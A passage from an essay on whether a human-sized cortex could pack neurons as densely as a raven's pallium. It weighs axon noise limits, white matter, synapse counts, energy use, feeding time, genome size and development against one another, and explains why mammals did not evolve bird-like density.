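| Exponent b | Source of the exponent | Neurons in 1,233 g | Compared with human cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | Constant density | 148 billion | 9.1 times |
| 1.087 | Primate cortex | 101 billion | 6.2 times |
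| 1.200 | Assumed | 66 billion | 4.1 times |
| 1.576 | Non-primate cortex | 25 billion | 1.6 times |
| 1.744 | Rodent cortex | 19 billion | 1.2 times |
| 2.4 | Chicken to ostrich | 9 billion | 0.5 times |

The enlarged raven pallium would have more neurons than the human cortex for any exponent below about 1.85. Raven tissue is so dense to begin with that the pallium would have slightly more neurons even under the steep rodent rule.

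All of these figures extrapolate far beyond the birds whose neurons researchers have counted. The human cortex is 123 times as heavy as the raven's pallium and 82 times as heavy as the ostrich's. Güntürkün and colleagues note that even the largest birds known from Australia's past, the 600-kilogram dromornithids, had brains of only 123 grams. By comparison, when Herculano-Houzel predicted the human neuron count from small primates, she extrapolated over a 16-fold increase in brain mass, and she could check the result against human brains.

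### Shorter distances and slower axons

Packing the same number of neurons more densely shortens the distances between them. At the raven's density, a human cortex with its 16.3 billion neurons would weigh 136 grams, and distances within it would be about 48% of what they are now.

How much time this saves depends on how far the axons have to shrink as well. With d as the axon's diameter, the usual approximations are

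speed of a myelinated axon ∝ d

speed of an unmyelinated axon ∝ √d

Because of the second relation, doubling an axon's width speeds up its signals by only about 40%, as Balasubramanian told Fox. Most axons in the grey matter lack myelin, while many of the long ones in the white matter have it.

The table gives the conduction delay, which is distance divided by speed, as a multiple of the delay in a human brain.

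| | Delay, myelinated | Delay, unmyelinated |
|---|---|---|
| Human neuron number, axons as thick as before | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Human neuron number, axons thinner in proportion | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Nine times the neurons in the same mass, axons thinner in proportion | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The first row is unrealistic, because axons of the original thickness would not fit in a brain a ninth of the size. In the second row, signals in myelinated axons take as long as before, because their lower speed exactly cancels out the shorter distance, but delays in local circuits are about 30% shorter.

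The last row describes the imagined brain with 148 billion neurons. It is as large as a human brain, so signals have just as far to travel, and they take twice as long to cross its long connections. Dense packing can make a brain faster or give it more neurons, but if all the saved space is filled with neurons, the distances don't get shorter.

### How thin an axon can be

Axons can't become thinner indefinitely. Nerve impulses depend on ion channels, pores in the membrane that open and close partly at random. A thin axon has a much higher internal resistance than a thick one, so less of the current from one open channel drains away along the fibre, and that current can set off a false impulse.

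In *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2002) simulated axons between 0.025 and 3 micrometres wide. Below 0.1 micrometres, a single channel could trigger an impulse, and the axons fired spontaneously more than five times a second. Doubling or halving the density of channels did not remove the effect. In later work with John White, published in 2005 and described in *Axon size matters*, they used data from rodent and squid axons and found that spontaneous firing rises exponentially as diameter falls.

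The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres wide, so evolution seems to have reached this limit in some places. Better ion channels might move the limit a little, but Betancourt (2026) concludes in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function* that random thermal motion ultimately constrains what neurons can compute.

As axons get thinner, their timing becomes imprecise before they become useless. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, modelled an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the average for the cerebellum's granule cells. Impulses rarely failed, but the standard deviation of their arrival times grew from 0.38 milliseconds at the start to about 0.6 milliseconds after two millimetres, by which point each impulse carried about a quarter less information. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres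 were reliable. These figures come from a model of a squid axon at 6.3 °C, but the same kinds of error appeared in a model of a rodent axon at body temperature.

Thin axons are a bigger problem in a large brain because timing errors accumulate with distance. A human brain, unlike a raven's, has connections 10 centimetres long. If the errors in successive stretches of axon are independent, the simulated figures for two millimetres imply a standard deviation in arrival time of about 3 milliseconds over that distance, though this is a long extrapolation. A large brain therefore needs some thicker axons that a small one doesn't.

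The grey matter has more room for denser packing. Faisal and Laughlin give an average width of 0.3 micrometres for the local axon branches of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Human grey matter has about 26 million neurons per gram. Shrinking every part of each neuron until the density reached 120 million per gram would reduce those branches to about 0.18 micrometres. That is above the limit but well within the noisy range, and branches already thinner than average could fall below the limit.

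Neurons can also save space by having shorter axons. Grey matter contains up to four kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre, or about 15 centimetres for each neuron in human grey matter. At the raven's neuron density, the same total would be about 3 centimetres per neuron, with axons of the same thickness. Shorter axons could save a lot of space, because axons and dendrites each fill about a third of the grey matter in mammals of all brain sizes, according to *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization*.

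Cell bodies are a much smaller obstacle. The same noise limits them to a minimum width of about 3 micrometres, and a sphere that size would fill less than 0.2% of the tissue available to each neuron in a raven's pallium. The practical minimum may be somewhat higher. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* finds frequent spontaneous firing in simulated compartments below 5 micrometres, and calculates that they would be too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power their impulses. But even a 5-micrometre cell body would fill less than 1% of the space.

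So noise does not prevent a large brain from having grey matter as dense as a raven's, provided that most of its neurons connect only to others nearby.

### Room for long-distance connections

Some neurons still have to connect distant parts of the brain, but every neuron can't connect directly to every other. For 16.3 billion neurons, that would take about 2.7 × 10^20 connections. At half a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, roughly the density in human cortex, the synapses alone would fill more than 500 cubic metres. Most connections therefore have to be local, and a limited number of axons run through the white matter.

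White matter grows faster than grey matter mainly because of distance. Suppose that neuron density, the thickness of long axons and the share of neurons that have them are the same in every brain. The number of long axons is then proportional to the volume of grey matter, G, and their length to its cube root, so

white matter volume ∝ G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3)

*Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* finds that white matter volume scales with grey matter volume to the power of 1.18 in 18 monkeys, apes and humans, so doubling the grey matter goes with 2.3 times as much white matter. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, report that earlier studies, including Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), found exponents between 1.22 and 1.33.

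Earlier studies treated this as one rule for all mammals. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues tested it by relating white matter to the number of neurons in five rodents, ten primates and a tree shrew. They estimated the total length of the long axons from the number of non-neuronal cells in the white matter, assuming that most of these cells make myelin. They used a mathematical model to infer how many neurons have long axons and how long signals take to travel. The table shows what their exponents imply for a cortex with ten times as many neurons.

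| With ten times the cortical neurons | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of white matter | 102 times | 12 times |
| Share of neurons with axons in the white matter | No clear change | 0.7 times |
| Average cross-section of those axons | 2.1 times | No clear change |
| Travel time | 3.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Capacity of long connections | 2.8 times | 4.5 times |

Capacity here means the number of neurons with long axons divided by the travel time. In both primates and rodents, it rises more slowly than the total number of neurons, so each added neuron contributes less to communication across the brain, though primates do better than rodents.

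Primates seem to save space by keeping their axons thin and by having a smaller share of neurons with long axons as brains get larger. Herculano-Houzel's group had already reported the falling share in 2010, but it is less certain than the thin axons. Its exponent is −0.159 ± 0.137, and it comes from a model instead of a count of connections. The data also leave out humans. But *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* supports the finding. In its brain scans of 14 primate species, including humans, larger brains were less connected overall, particularly over long distances.

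This makes the figure of 148 billion neurons look unrealistic. The human cortex has about 600 grams of white matter, or 37 grams for every billion neurons, and packing neurons more densely in the grey matter does not reduce the white matter they need. A billion neurons at the raven's density weigh 8.3 grams. Adding 37 grams of white matter would bring that to about 45 grams, so a 1,233-gram cortex would have room for only 27 billion neurons. The table shows how many would fit with less white matter per neuron.

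| White matter per neuron, compared with humans | Neurons in 1,233 g | Grey matter | Delay if the saving comes from thinner axons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 27 billion | 230 g | Same |
| Half | 46 billion | 380 g | 1.4 times |
| A quarter | 70 billion | 590 g | 2 times |
| A tenth | 103 billion | 850 g | 3.2 times |

The brain could also save white matter if fewer neurons had long axons. This would avoid the extra delay, but more neurons would depend on their neighbours for long-distance connections. If the share of neurons with long axons fell only as fast as the primate trend suggests, the cortex would have about 29 billion neurons. A cortex with the 66 billion neurons predicted by an exponent of 1.2 would have little more than a quarter of the human amount of white matter per neuron. These estimates are rough, since the raven's density already includes the fibres in its own pallium,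 but they show that white matter would take up much of the space saved by smaller neurons.

Dense packing looks more useful if the human cortex keeps its 16.3 billion neurons. With grey matter as dense as a raven's, and long axons as numerous and thick as they are now, the cortex would weigh about 610 grams, half its present weight. Its long connections would be about a fifth shorter, and signals would cross them in about a fifth less time. Dense packing would therefore suit an animal that benefited from a lighter or quicker brain, even if it could not use many more neurons.

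Birds might also need less long-distance wiring than mammals. Güntürkün and colleagues describe the pigeon's pallium as a small-world network, in which most connections are local and a few well-connected hubs keep the routes between distant areas short. But they say mammalian brains are arranged in much the same way, so this arrangement does not show that birds could do without the white matter that a larger brain needs. The pigeon's pallium also weighs less than a gram, and the studies of white matter described here did not include birds.

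### Synapses per neuron

Packing neurons more densely may not add connections. If a cubic millimetre of grey matter holds about the same number of synapses however many neurons it contains, then neurons packed nine times as densely will each have about a ninth as many synapses. The evidence is fragmentary, but it suggests that synapse density varies much less than neuron density.

*Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* gives a density of 830 million synapses per cubic millimetre in the monkey's primary visual cortex, the average of two quite different estimates. It also cites a measurement of 630 million in the touch area of the rat's cortex. For humans, *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 4,087 synapses in 8,354 cubic micrometres from the outer two layers of the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory.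 That is about 490 million per cubic millimetre, but the samples left out cell bodies and blood vessels, so the density of whole tissue would be a little lower.

Few comparable measurements exist for birds, and the useful ones come from parts of the zebra finch's brain that control song. In *Excitatory and inhibitory synapse reorganization immediately after critical sensory experience*, Huang, Khaled and colleagues (2018) counted synapses under an electron microscope in HVC, a song area in the pallium, and found 500 to 800 million per cubic millimetre in young males. In *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, Rother, Januszewski and colleagues (2025) mapped about 20 million synapses in a small block of Area X, a song area beneath the pallium. Dividing by the block's volume gives about 790 million per cubic millimetre. These densities fall within the mammalian range.

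The table combines these densities with neuron counts. The raven's synapse density is an assumption based on the finch.

| | Neurons per mm³ | Synapses per mm³ | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, grey matter | 27,000 | 490 million | 18,000 |
| Monkey primary visual cortex | 210,000 | 830 million | 3,950 |
| Raven pallium | 124,000 | 500–800 million | 4,000–6,400 |
| Zebra finch Area X | 340,000 | 790 million | 2,300 |

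The human figure is the least certain, because it applies the synapse density of one region to the whole cortex. Still, the neurons in dense tissue clearly have far fewer synapses each. A direct count also supports the low numbers in birds. Kornfeld, Benezra and colleagues (2017), in *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network*, estimated that neurons of one type in HVC each receive about 1,930 synapses along 3.2 millimetres of dendrite.

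The monkey's primary visual cortex is much denser in neurons than the raven's pallium and about as dense as that of the rook, the densest of the crows, which has roughly 204,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Layered mammalian cortex can therefore work at crow-like density. But the primary visual cortex is a specialised sensory area. If synapse density is the same throughout the cortex, as the macaque model assumes, neurons in sparser areas have more synapses each, and those in the primary visual cortex have the fewest. Areas that combine many kinds of information may need the larger, better-connected neurons.

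Human grey matter has room for about 300 trillion synapses. If the imagined human-sized brain had 27 billion neurons, 1.7 times as many as ours, and as much white matter per neuron as a human brain, it would have only about a third as many synapses. White matter would take up so much of the cortex that only 230 grams of grey matter would remain, little more than a third of the human amount. Reducing the white matter per neuron to a quarter of the human level would bring the number of synapses almost back to the human total.

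This is a problem if learning and memory depend mainly on the number of synapses, and less of one if they depend mainly on the number of neurons. Capuchin monkeys probably have several times as many synapses as ravens but do not seem correspondingly more capable, although the available tests might not reveal a difference.

More synapses are not always better within a species, either. In Huang's study, the density of excitatory synapses in HVC fell by about a quarter in young finches after they heard an adult's song for one day. Among eight birds that had longer tutoring, those with fewer excitatory synapses copied the song more accurately. A brain can evidently learn by removing connections, so the number of connections is a poor measure of how useful they are. This is weak evidence about a brain that starts with fewer synapses, however, because learning can only remove connections that already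 exist.

### Whether larger neurons do more

If a human neuron did as much work as nine raven neurons, the 148-billion-neuron brain would have no advantage over a human brain, even if it could be built. The 27-billion-neuron design would lose its advantage if a human neuron did as much work as only 1.7 of the smaller ones.

*Beyond scaling* describes the most relevant comparison of single neurons, by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues in 2021. They recorded from large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex in ten mammals, from the Etruscan shrew to humans. In nine of the species, larger neurons had more ion channels per unit of membrane, enough to keep the total capacity for electrical current per cubic millimetre of cortex about the same. This capacity, like the number of synapses, seems to depend more on the volume of tissue than on the number of neurons in it.

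Humans were the exception, with fewer channels than the rule predicts. *Vulnerability of Human Cerebellar Neurons to Degeneration in Ataxia-Causing Channelopathies* cites this as evidence that human neurons are not just enlarged versions of those in other mammals. This doesn't mean that human neurons compute more. Fewer channels could save energy or change how a neuron combines its inputs, and recordings from single cells can't show which effect matters for intelligence.

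Dendrites are a more direct reason to think that large neurons might do more. *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents* summarises evidence that the dendrites of some human neurons are more compartmentalised than those of rodents, so activity in one branch has less influence on the rest of the cell. Each branch could then do some processing of its own. But the separation might also be a drawback of long dendrites, which weaken signals from distant synapses before they reach the cell body.

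The same paper cites a study that found longer and more complex dendrites in people with higher IQ scores. If larger dendrites contribute to those higher scores, shrinking human neurons to bird size could lower intelligence. The evidence is a correlation, however, and this kind of tissue comes from patients having brain surgery, usually for epilepsy or a tumour. Other comparisons find human neurons less distinctive. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, notes that dendrites are longer in most large-brained species, and emphasises how consistent the electrical properties and circuits of pyramidal neurons are across mammals.

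*Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* suggests that birds need more neurons to do the same computations because they lack pyramidal cells and therefore can't make long connections. The claim about long connections is too strong, since neurons in HVC send axons to other song areas and some in the arcopallium reach the spinal cord. Also, if birds needed more neurons, crows should do worse than monkeys with similar neuron counts, and tests so far show no sign of that. Until a harder test separates crows from monkeys, the best guess is that large neurons do somewhat more than small ones, but probably not nine times as much.

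### Fixed limits and trade-offs

The closest thing to a fixed limit on neuron density is the minimum width of an axon, which is set by the random behaviour of ion channels. The thinnest known axons have already reached it. But this minimum does not directly determine how densely neurons can be packed, since shorter axons also save space. Crow brains and the monkey's visual cortex both reach high densities even though their ion channels behave just as randomly.

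The other constraints are trade-offs. A large brain can have thinner long axons if it can tolerate slower communication, or fewer of them if its regions can work more independently. It can have more neurons if each needs fewer synapses. The best balance depends on what the brain has to do, so it can't be calculated from physics alone. Dense packing would impair tasks that require quick exchanges between distant regions more than tasks that a local circuit could handle.

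A cortex with the mass of a human's and the neuron density of a raven's throughout is therefore unlikely to work anything like a human's. A count between 27 and 70 billion neurons is more plausible, but the upper part of that range would require large cuts in long-distance wiring, and the lower part would leave the brain with fewer synapses than a human has.

A less drastic change would be to make only part of the cortex denser. If a tenth of human grey matter had the raven's density, and all the additional neurons connected only locally, the cortex would have about 22 billion neurons, over a third more than now. It would need no extra white matter and lose no grey matter. Each neuron in the dense part would have fewer synapses, as neurons in the monkey's visual cortex do. This gain is much smaller than the ninefold increase, but it requires no tissue denser than mammals already have.

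## Why mammals did not evolve bird-like density

A monkey's primary visual cortex has about as many neurons per gram as a rook's pallium, so mammals can grow cortex that dense. But no mammal counted so far has a large cortex that is this dense throughout. The reason may be a trade-off, in which the extra food that dense tissue needed, or the connections lost, outweighed its benefits. It may instead be a developmental constraint, meaning that mammalian embryos can't build a whole cortex from such small neurons without disrupting something else. Or it may be an accident of history, in which early mammals happened to have larger neurons and selection never moved most of their descendants far from that starting point.

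These explanations have different implications for the headroom view. If a trade-off kept density low, density should change when the benefits or drawbacks change, and a well-fed mammal might benefit from a denser cortex. If development constrains density, selection should barely change it, however useful a change would be, and mammals would be limited even though neurons themselves could perform better. If evolutionary history is the reason, a mammal with a crow-like cortex would do at least as well as existing mammals, whose densities are then weak evidence about any limit. More than one explanation can apply, since an inherited design can give a later change drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

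### The energy cost of a neuron

The most obvious drawback of having more neurons is that the animal needs more food. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel combined her neuron counts for six species (mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human) with published measurements of how much glucose their brains use when the animals are awake and resting. For each species she multiplied glucose use per gram by brain mass, then divided by the number of neurons. Glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold across the species, although the number of neurons varied 1,213-fold. On average, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, which comes to 516 kilocalories a day for a human brain.

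If a neuron uses the same amount of energy whatever its size, packing neurons more tightly doesn't reduce their total energy use, and each gram of tissue uses more. The mouse brain, the densest of the six brains, uses 0.89 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, and the human brain uses 0.31.

Six species are too few to show that neuron density causes this difference, because the densest brains were also the smallest. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, had found that a brain's energy use rises with its volume to the power of 0.86, so larger brains use less energy per gram. Density also poorly explains some of Herculano-Houzel's own figures. The macaque and the baboon have the same neuron density, but the baboon's brain uses 22% more glucose per gram. The squirrel's brain is only 17% denser than the macaque's but uses 67%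 more glucose per gram.

The average also combines brain regions with very different energy use. A billion neurons in the cortex use about 15.6 kilocalories a day, while a billion in the cerebellum use only about 0.9. The cortical rate is better for estimating the energy needs of a bigger cortex.

Bird neurons seem to use much less energy than mammalian neurons. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, scanned pigeons with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive form of glucose. They divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons, using densities from the 2016 bird survey, and found that glucose use per neuron was about a third of the mammalian average. In *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022), von Eugen says that the neurons' small size could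 explain some saving, but not one this large.

In Cosmos' *Bird Brain*, von Eugen suggests that high body temperature and the layout of the bird brain, as well as neuron size, help explain why bird neurons use so little energy. A comparison with the rat supports her view that size is not the only factor. The rat's brain has 111 million neurons per gram and the pigeon's pallium 118 million, so their neurons must be about the same size on average. Yet if the pigeon's whole-brain average applies to its pallium, each neuron there uses a third as much glucose as a mammalian neuron. A gram of pigeon pallium would then use about 0.23 micromoles of glucose a minute, while a gram of rat brain uses 0.68. Warmth is a plausible factor because *A short natural history of mental time travels* notes that it reduces the energy needed for nerve impulses, but nobody has shown how much of the saving it explains.

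The pigeon is only one species, and it is neither a crow nor a parrot. *Rapid 18F-FDG Uptake in Brain of Awake, Behaving Rat and Anesthetized Chicken* reports that the radioactive glucose used in such scans washes out of the brain very quickly in starlings and crows. If the same happens in pigeons, their brains would appear to use less glucose than they do, unless the calculation allows for the loss. Errors in the neuron counts are unlikely to be large enough to produce a threefold difference.

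The table prices the imagined human-sized brains at these rates, in kilocalories a day. The bird rates are a third of the mammalian ones.

| Cortical neurons | Mammal, whole-brain rate | Bird, whole-brain rate | Mammal, cortical rate | Bird, cortical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 billion (human) | 98 | 33 | 250 | 85 |
| 27 billion | 160 | 54 | 420 | 140 |
| 66 billion | 400 | 130 | 1,030 | 340 |
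| 148 billion | 890 | 300 | 2,300 | 770 |

If each neuron used as much energy as a mammalian cortical neuron, a cortex with 148 billion neurons would need about as much food as an entire person does now. It would also be hard to cool and to supply with blood. Each gram would contain 120 million neurons and use 1.8 micromoles of glucose per minute, twice as much as a gram of mouse brain, and the cortex would be thousands of times heavier than a mouse's brain. If each neuron used only as much energy as a bird neuron, a cortex with 66 billion neurons would use only about 90 kilocalories a day more than the human cortex does.

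Energy use per neuron therefore matters more than neuron density. Birds may have been able to support many neurons because each one used little energy. A mammal whose neurons became smaller but used the same amount of energy would have had a lighter brain that needed just as much food. It is unknown whether mammalian neurons could use as little energy as a pigeon's.

### Warm blood

Energy may also help explain the much larger difference between reptiles and warm-blooded animals. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* points out that neurons use energy even at rest, which is a serious drain on an animal that survives on very little. For an animal that already burns a lot of energy to stay warm, extra neurons increase its total needs by only a small percentage. The naked mole-rat seems to fit this explanation. It is a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor temperature control,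 and the neuron density in its telencephalon is about as low as a reptile's.

In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar and colleagues doubt that warm blood and dense brains evolved together. Some cold-blooded fish have high neuron densities, and density has changed within warm-blooded groups without notable changes in how the animals regulate their temperature. The fossil record also fits the idea poorly. Several lines of evidence suggest that predatory dinosaurs were warm-blooded from early on, yet some of their lineages kept small brains with an ancestral shape for about 150 million years.

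Fossils can test only the part of the idea that concerns brain size. But the fish are strong evidence against any claim that dense tissue requires warm blood. A high metabolic rate probably makes it easier for an animal to supply many neurons with energy but does not determine how tightly they are packed.

### Feeding time and cooking

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, worked out how many neurons a primate can feed. They estimated the daily energy needs of 11 primate species from body mass and divided these by the hours each species spends feeding. The energy gained per hour rose with body mass to the power of 0.526. They then set a day's intake equal to a day's costs:

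H × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

H is hours of feeding, M is body mass in kilograms, and N is billions of neurons. The body's energy needs rise faster with mass than energy intake does, so beyond a certain size a bigger body leaves less energy for the brain.

| Hours of feeding a day | Most neurons affordable | Body mass at that maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
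| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

A gorilla weighs far more than the best mass for its feeding time, and the researchers estimate that it has only 33 billion neurons. To have a brain that makes up 2% of its body, as the human brain does, it would need another 122 billion neurons and more than two extra hours of feeding a day. It already feeds for almost eight hours, and sometimes for ten.

A 70-kilogram human on an ape's raw diet would have to feed for about 9.3 hours a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think this was not feasible, and that cooking solved the problem from *Homo erectus* onward by making food quicker to chew and easier to digest. If the rest of the brain stayed the same, a person with 66 billion cortical neurons would need to feed on this diet for 12.6 hours a day if each neuron used energy at the mammalian cortical rate, or 9.7 hours at the bird rate. With 148 billion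 cortical neurons, they would need 18 hours at the mammalian rate or 11.5 at the bird rate.

The match between predicted and observed feeding times for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans is the model's best-looking result, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had used observed feeding times to estimate intake per hour. They also had no direct measure of how much an ape could eat in an hour, so they couldn't distinguish an ape that stops when it is full from one that can't find more food. Better evidence is that orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce, and that those in Borneo, where the food is poorer, have a smaller cranial capacity than those in Sumatra.

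Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, reject both the model and the role of cooking. They argue that energy gained per hour depends mainly on how an animal finds food, and that early humans ate seeds and meat, which apes rarely eat. Modern hunter-gatherers obtain roughly 430 to 1,000 kilocalories per hour of foraging, while the original model assumes 200 to 250. This is a strong objection to applying an ape's diet to humans, but a weaker one to the role of cooking, since those hunter-gatherers cook.

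Cornélio and colleagues also argue that there is little trade-off between body and brain. By their calculation, a 110-kilogram gorilla that lost 10 kilograms could feed 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion. But exchanging body mass for neurons is still a trade-off, even at that favorable rate, and the rate depends on their assumption that the lighter gorilla would find just as much food. In the original model, a smaller ape also eats less per hour, so the same weight loss would support only about 8 billion more neurons.

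Their evidence on dates is more damaging to the cooking hypothesis. Maximum brain size in the human lineage rose fairly steadily over about four million years, but the earliest strong evidence that humans controlled fire is 790,000 years old. *Homo erectus* appeared about a million years before that. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, is more sympathetic to an early date, because a surprising number of sites from 1.5 million years ago onward have some burnt material. Traces of small fires rarely survive, so cooking probably began before the earliest good evidence of it. Even so, brains had already begun to grow by then. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* adds that making and keeping a fire takes planning, which may have been too much for an animal with a brain barely larger than an ape's.

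Cornélio's team also fed mice raw or roasted beef for four days and found no advantage from cooking. That contradicts an earlier experiment by Carmody and colleagues, but Cornélio's test was short and included no starchy roots, which cooking might improve more. Cooking is only one way to get more from food. *A model for brain life history evolution* finds that food processing in general, including pounding with stone tools, could have been enough for a substantial increase in brain size.

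These objections weaken the claim about cooking more than the broader claim that food limits the number of neurons. The broader claim helps explain why apes have fewer neurons than humans, but not why mammals have large neurons, because packing the same number into a smaller space would not reduce the amount of food an ape needs.

### Small cells and flight

Packing neurons tightly saves a bird a lot of weight. A raven weighs about 1.2 kilograms and has 2.2 billion neurons in a 15-gram brain. Under the rodent scaling rule, extrapolated from the capybara, a brain with that many neurons would weigh about 120 grams, a tenth of the raven's weight. Chappell attributes birds' small, tightly packed neurons to the need to save weight. Most mammals have much less to gain from a lighter brain. Halving the weight of the human brain would make a person about 1% lighter.

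Birds may have small cells because they have small genomes. According to *Karyotype Evolution in Birds*, bird genomes average 1.4 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, and mammalian genomes range from 1.7 to 8.4. Across vertebrates, cells with more DNA tend to be larger. *DNA repeat arrays in chicken and human genomes and the adaptive evolution of avian genome size* explains why flight might favour less DNA. Flying takes a lot of oxygen, and a small cell can exchange gases faster because it has more surface for its volume. Alternatively, the ancestor of birds may have lost the DNA by chance when its population was very small.

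An experiment on frogs shows that the amount of DNA can affect neuron size directly. In *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) chilled fertilised frog eggs so that they kept an extra set of chromosomes. The tadpoles had 1.5 times the usual DNA, and their forebrain neurons were about 1.5 times as large. Their brains were hardly any bigger than normal because they had only about two thirds as many cells. The tadpoles swam faster than normal ones when startled and more slowly afterwards, but the researchers found no difference in learning in a simple test of repeated startling.

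The experiment supports the idea that larger genomes lower neuron density, but the effect is too weak to explain most of the difference between birds and mammals. The human genome is about 2.5 times the size of an average bird's. If neuron volume rose in proportion to genome size, bird tissue would have about 2.5 times the neuron density of human tissue, but the rook's pallium has seven to eight times the neuron density of human grey matter. The mouse and human genomes are nearly the same size, yet the mouse's brain has three times as many neurons per gram. The ostrich has less than twice as much DNA as the chicken, but its pallium has less than a fifth of the chicken's neuron density.

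Other studies also suggest that cell size can change without a change in genome size. *Concerted evolution of body mass and cell size* (Czarnoleski, Labecka and colleagues, 2018) compared several cell types, but not neurons, in rodents and in relatives of the chicken. Larger species had larger cells in most tissues, with no sign that genome size was responsible.

The evidence that flight shrank the genome is also mixed. If it did, birds that flap continuously should lose DNA faster and show less change in certain short repeated sequences. *Flight style and metabolism shape the tempo of genome evolution in birds* confirms the first prediction but not the second, and concludes that something besides adaptation of genome size may be involved.

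Bats are a test of the flight explanation, because they need to be light and have small genomes for mammals. The dataset of Kverková and colleagues includes at least six bat species, and their analysis found no major shift in neuron density on the bat branch. Flight also cannot explain why crows and parrots went further than other birds, since pigeons and ducks are strong fliers but did not share the later increase in the core land birds. Flight may have given all birds small cells, but some other advantage must have led a few groups to evolve large brains made of them.

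### Growing neurons in the nest

Another explanation for the large neuron numbers of crows and parrots is that their brains can still be unfinished when they hatch. A chicken can walk and feed itself within hours of hatching, so most of its brain has to be working by then. Songbirds and parrots hatch blind and helpless, and their parents feed them for weeks.

Early in brain development, founder cells divide to make more founder cells. Later they switch to producing neurons, which do not divide again. A later switch allows extra rounds of division, and each full round doubles the number of founder cells. In songbirds and parrots, the switch is delayed in the forebrain, which goes on making many of its neurons after hatching. The raven's pallium has about 15 times as many neurons as the pigeon's, a difference that four extra doublings would more than cover. Parents feed the chicks after hatching,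 so the egg does not have to contain all the energy for this growth.

In placental mammals, nearly all cortical neurons form before birth, even in species such as mice, whose young are born helpless. The energy to make them therefore comes from the mother, through the placenta. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel mention a related proposal, the maternal energy hypothesis, in which the energy a mother can supply to the fetus limits the size of its brain.

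Making neurons takes only a small part of the energy a brain needs. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* estimates that the human brain's glucose use equals between half and three fifths of the body's resting energy use at birth and rises to about two thirds in childhood, years after most cortical neurons have formed. Human parents, like ravens, supply much of the energy for their young's brains after birth or hatching. A shortage of energy in the womb is therefore not an obvious reason for mammals to have so few neurons.

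Late production of neurons doesn't seem to be enough by itself, either. Long parental care may allow a brain to grow many neurons, but it doesn't make them small. Pigeon chicks also hatch helpless and depend on their parents, but adult pigeons don't have an unusual number of neurons. Marsupials are an even better test. A newborn kangaroo makes most of its cortical neurons in the pouch, where it nurses for months, yet Kverková's analysis found no increase in neuron density in the marsupial telencephalon.

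A strict developmental constraint on density is also hard to reconcile with the monkey's visual cortex and the differences between individuals. *Neuronal and non-neuronal scaling across brain regions within an intercross of domestic and wild chickens* finds that chickens with more neurons pack them more densely, while the size of the brain region makes little difference. Mice show a similar pattern. If some of that variation is genetic, selection could act on it in both birds and mammals. But density varies little within a species, and a slightly denser mouse brain doesn't prove that a mouse could grow tissue several times as dense.

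### How to recognise an accident of history

Kverková and colleagues take the small number of major shifts in 300 million years as a sign of strong constraints, but the other explanations fit rare change equally well. Selection would have preserved the existing density if it was nearly the best for most animals, and density would also have changed little in a lineage that never happened to produce the right mutations. At least one group of mammals, the primates, was able to depart from the usual rule. Primate neuron numbers have also evolved more freely in relation to body size than those of other groups, which could mean either weaker constraints or stronger selection.

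Evolutionary trade-offs are hard to demonstrate. Cornélio and colleagues cite a study of 100 mammal species that found no support, after accounting for body fat, for the popular idea that large brains evolved at the expense of the gut. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a correlation between brain size and mating system that disappeared when researchers also considered how the animals forage. Nobody has yet shown that mammals with a denser cortex have fewer offspring as a result.

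Showing that mammals lack bird-like density because of an accident of history would require evidence that they could have evolved a dense cortex, that it would have helped them reproduce, and that they lacked it only because the steps toward it never occurred or were harmful at first. The dense visual cortex of monkeys is partial evidence for the first point, but there is no evidence for the other two. The best guess is that mammals inherited fairly large, energy-intensive neurons, had little reason to save weight, and usually gained too little from extra neurons to make up for the extra food required.

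Shulman's argument about why brains stopped growing also applies to density. A mutation that made an ape's cortex denser and improved its planning would still tend to disappear if the ape needed so much more food that fewer of its young survived bad years. Such animals could be absent for this reason or because the design doesn't work, so their absence is only weak evidence that they are impossible.

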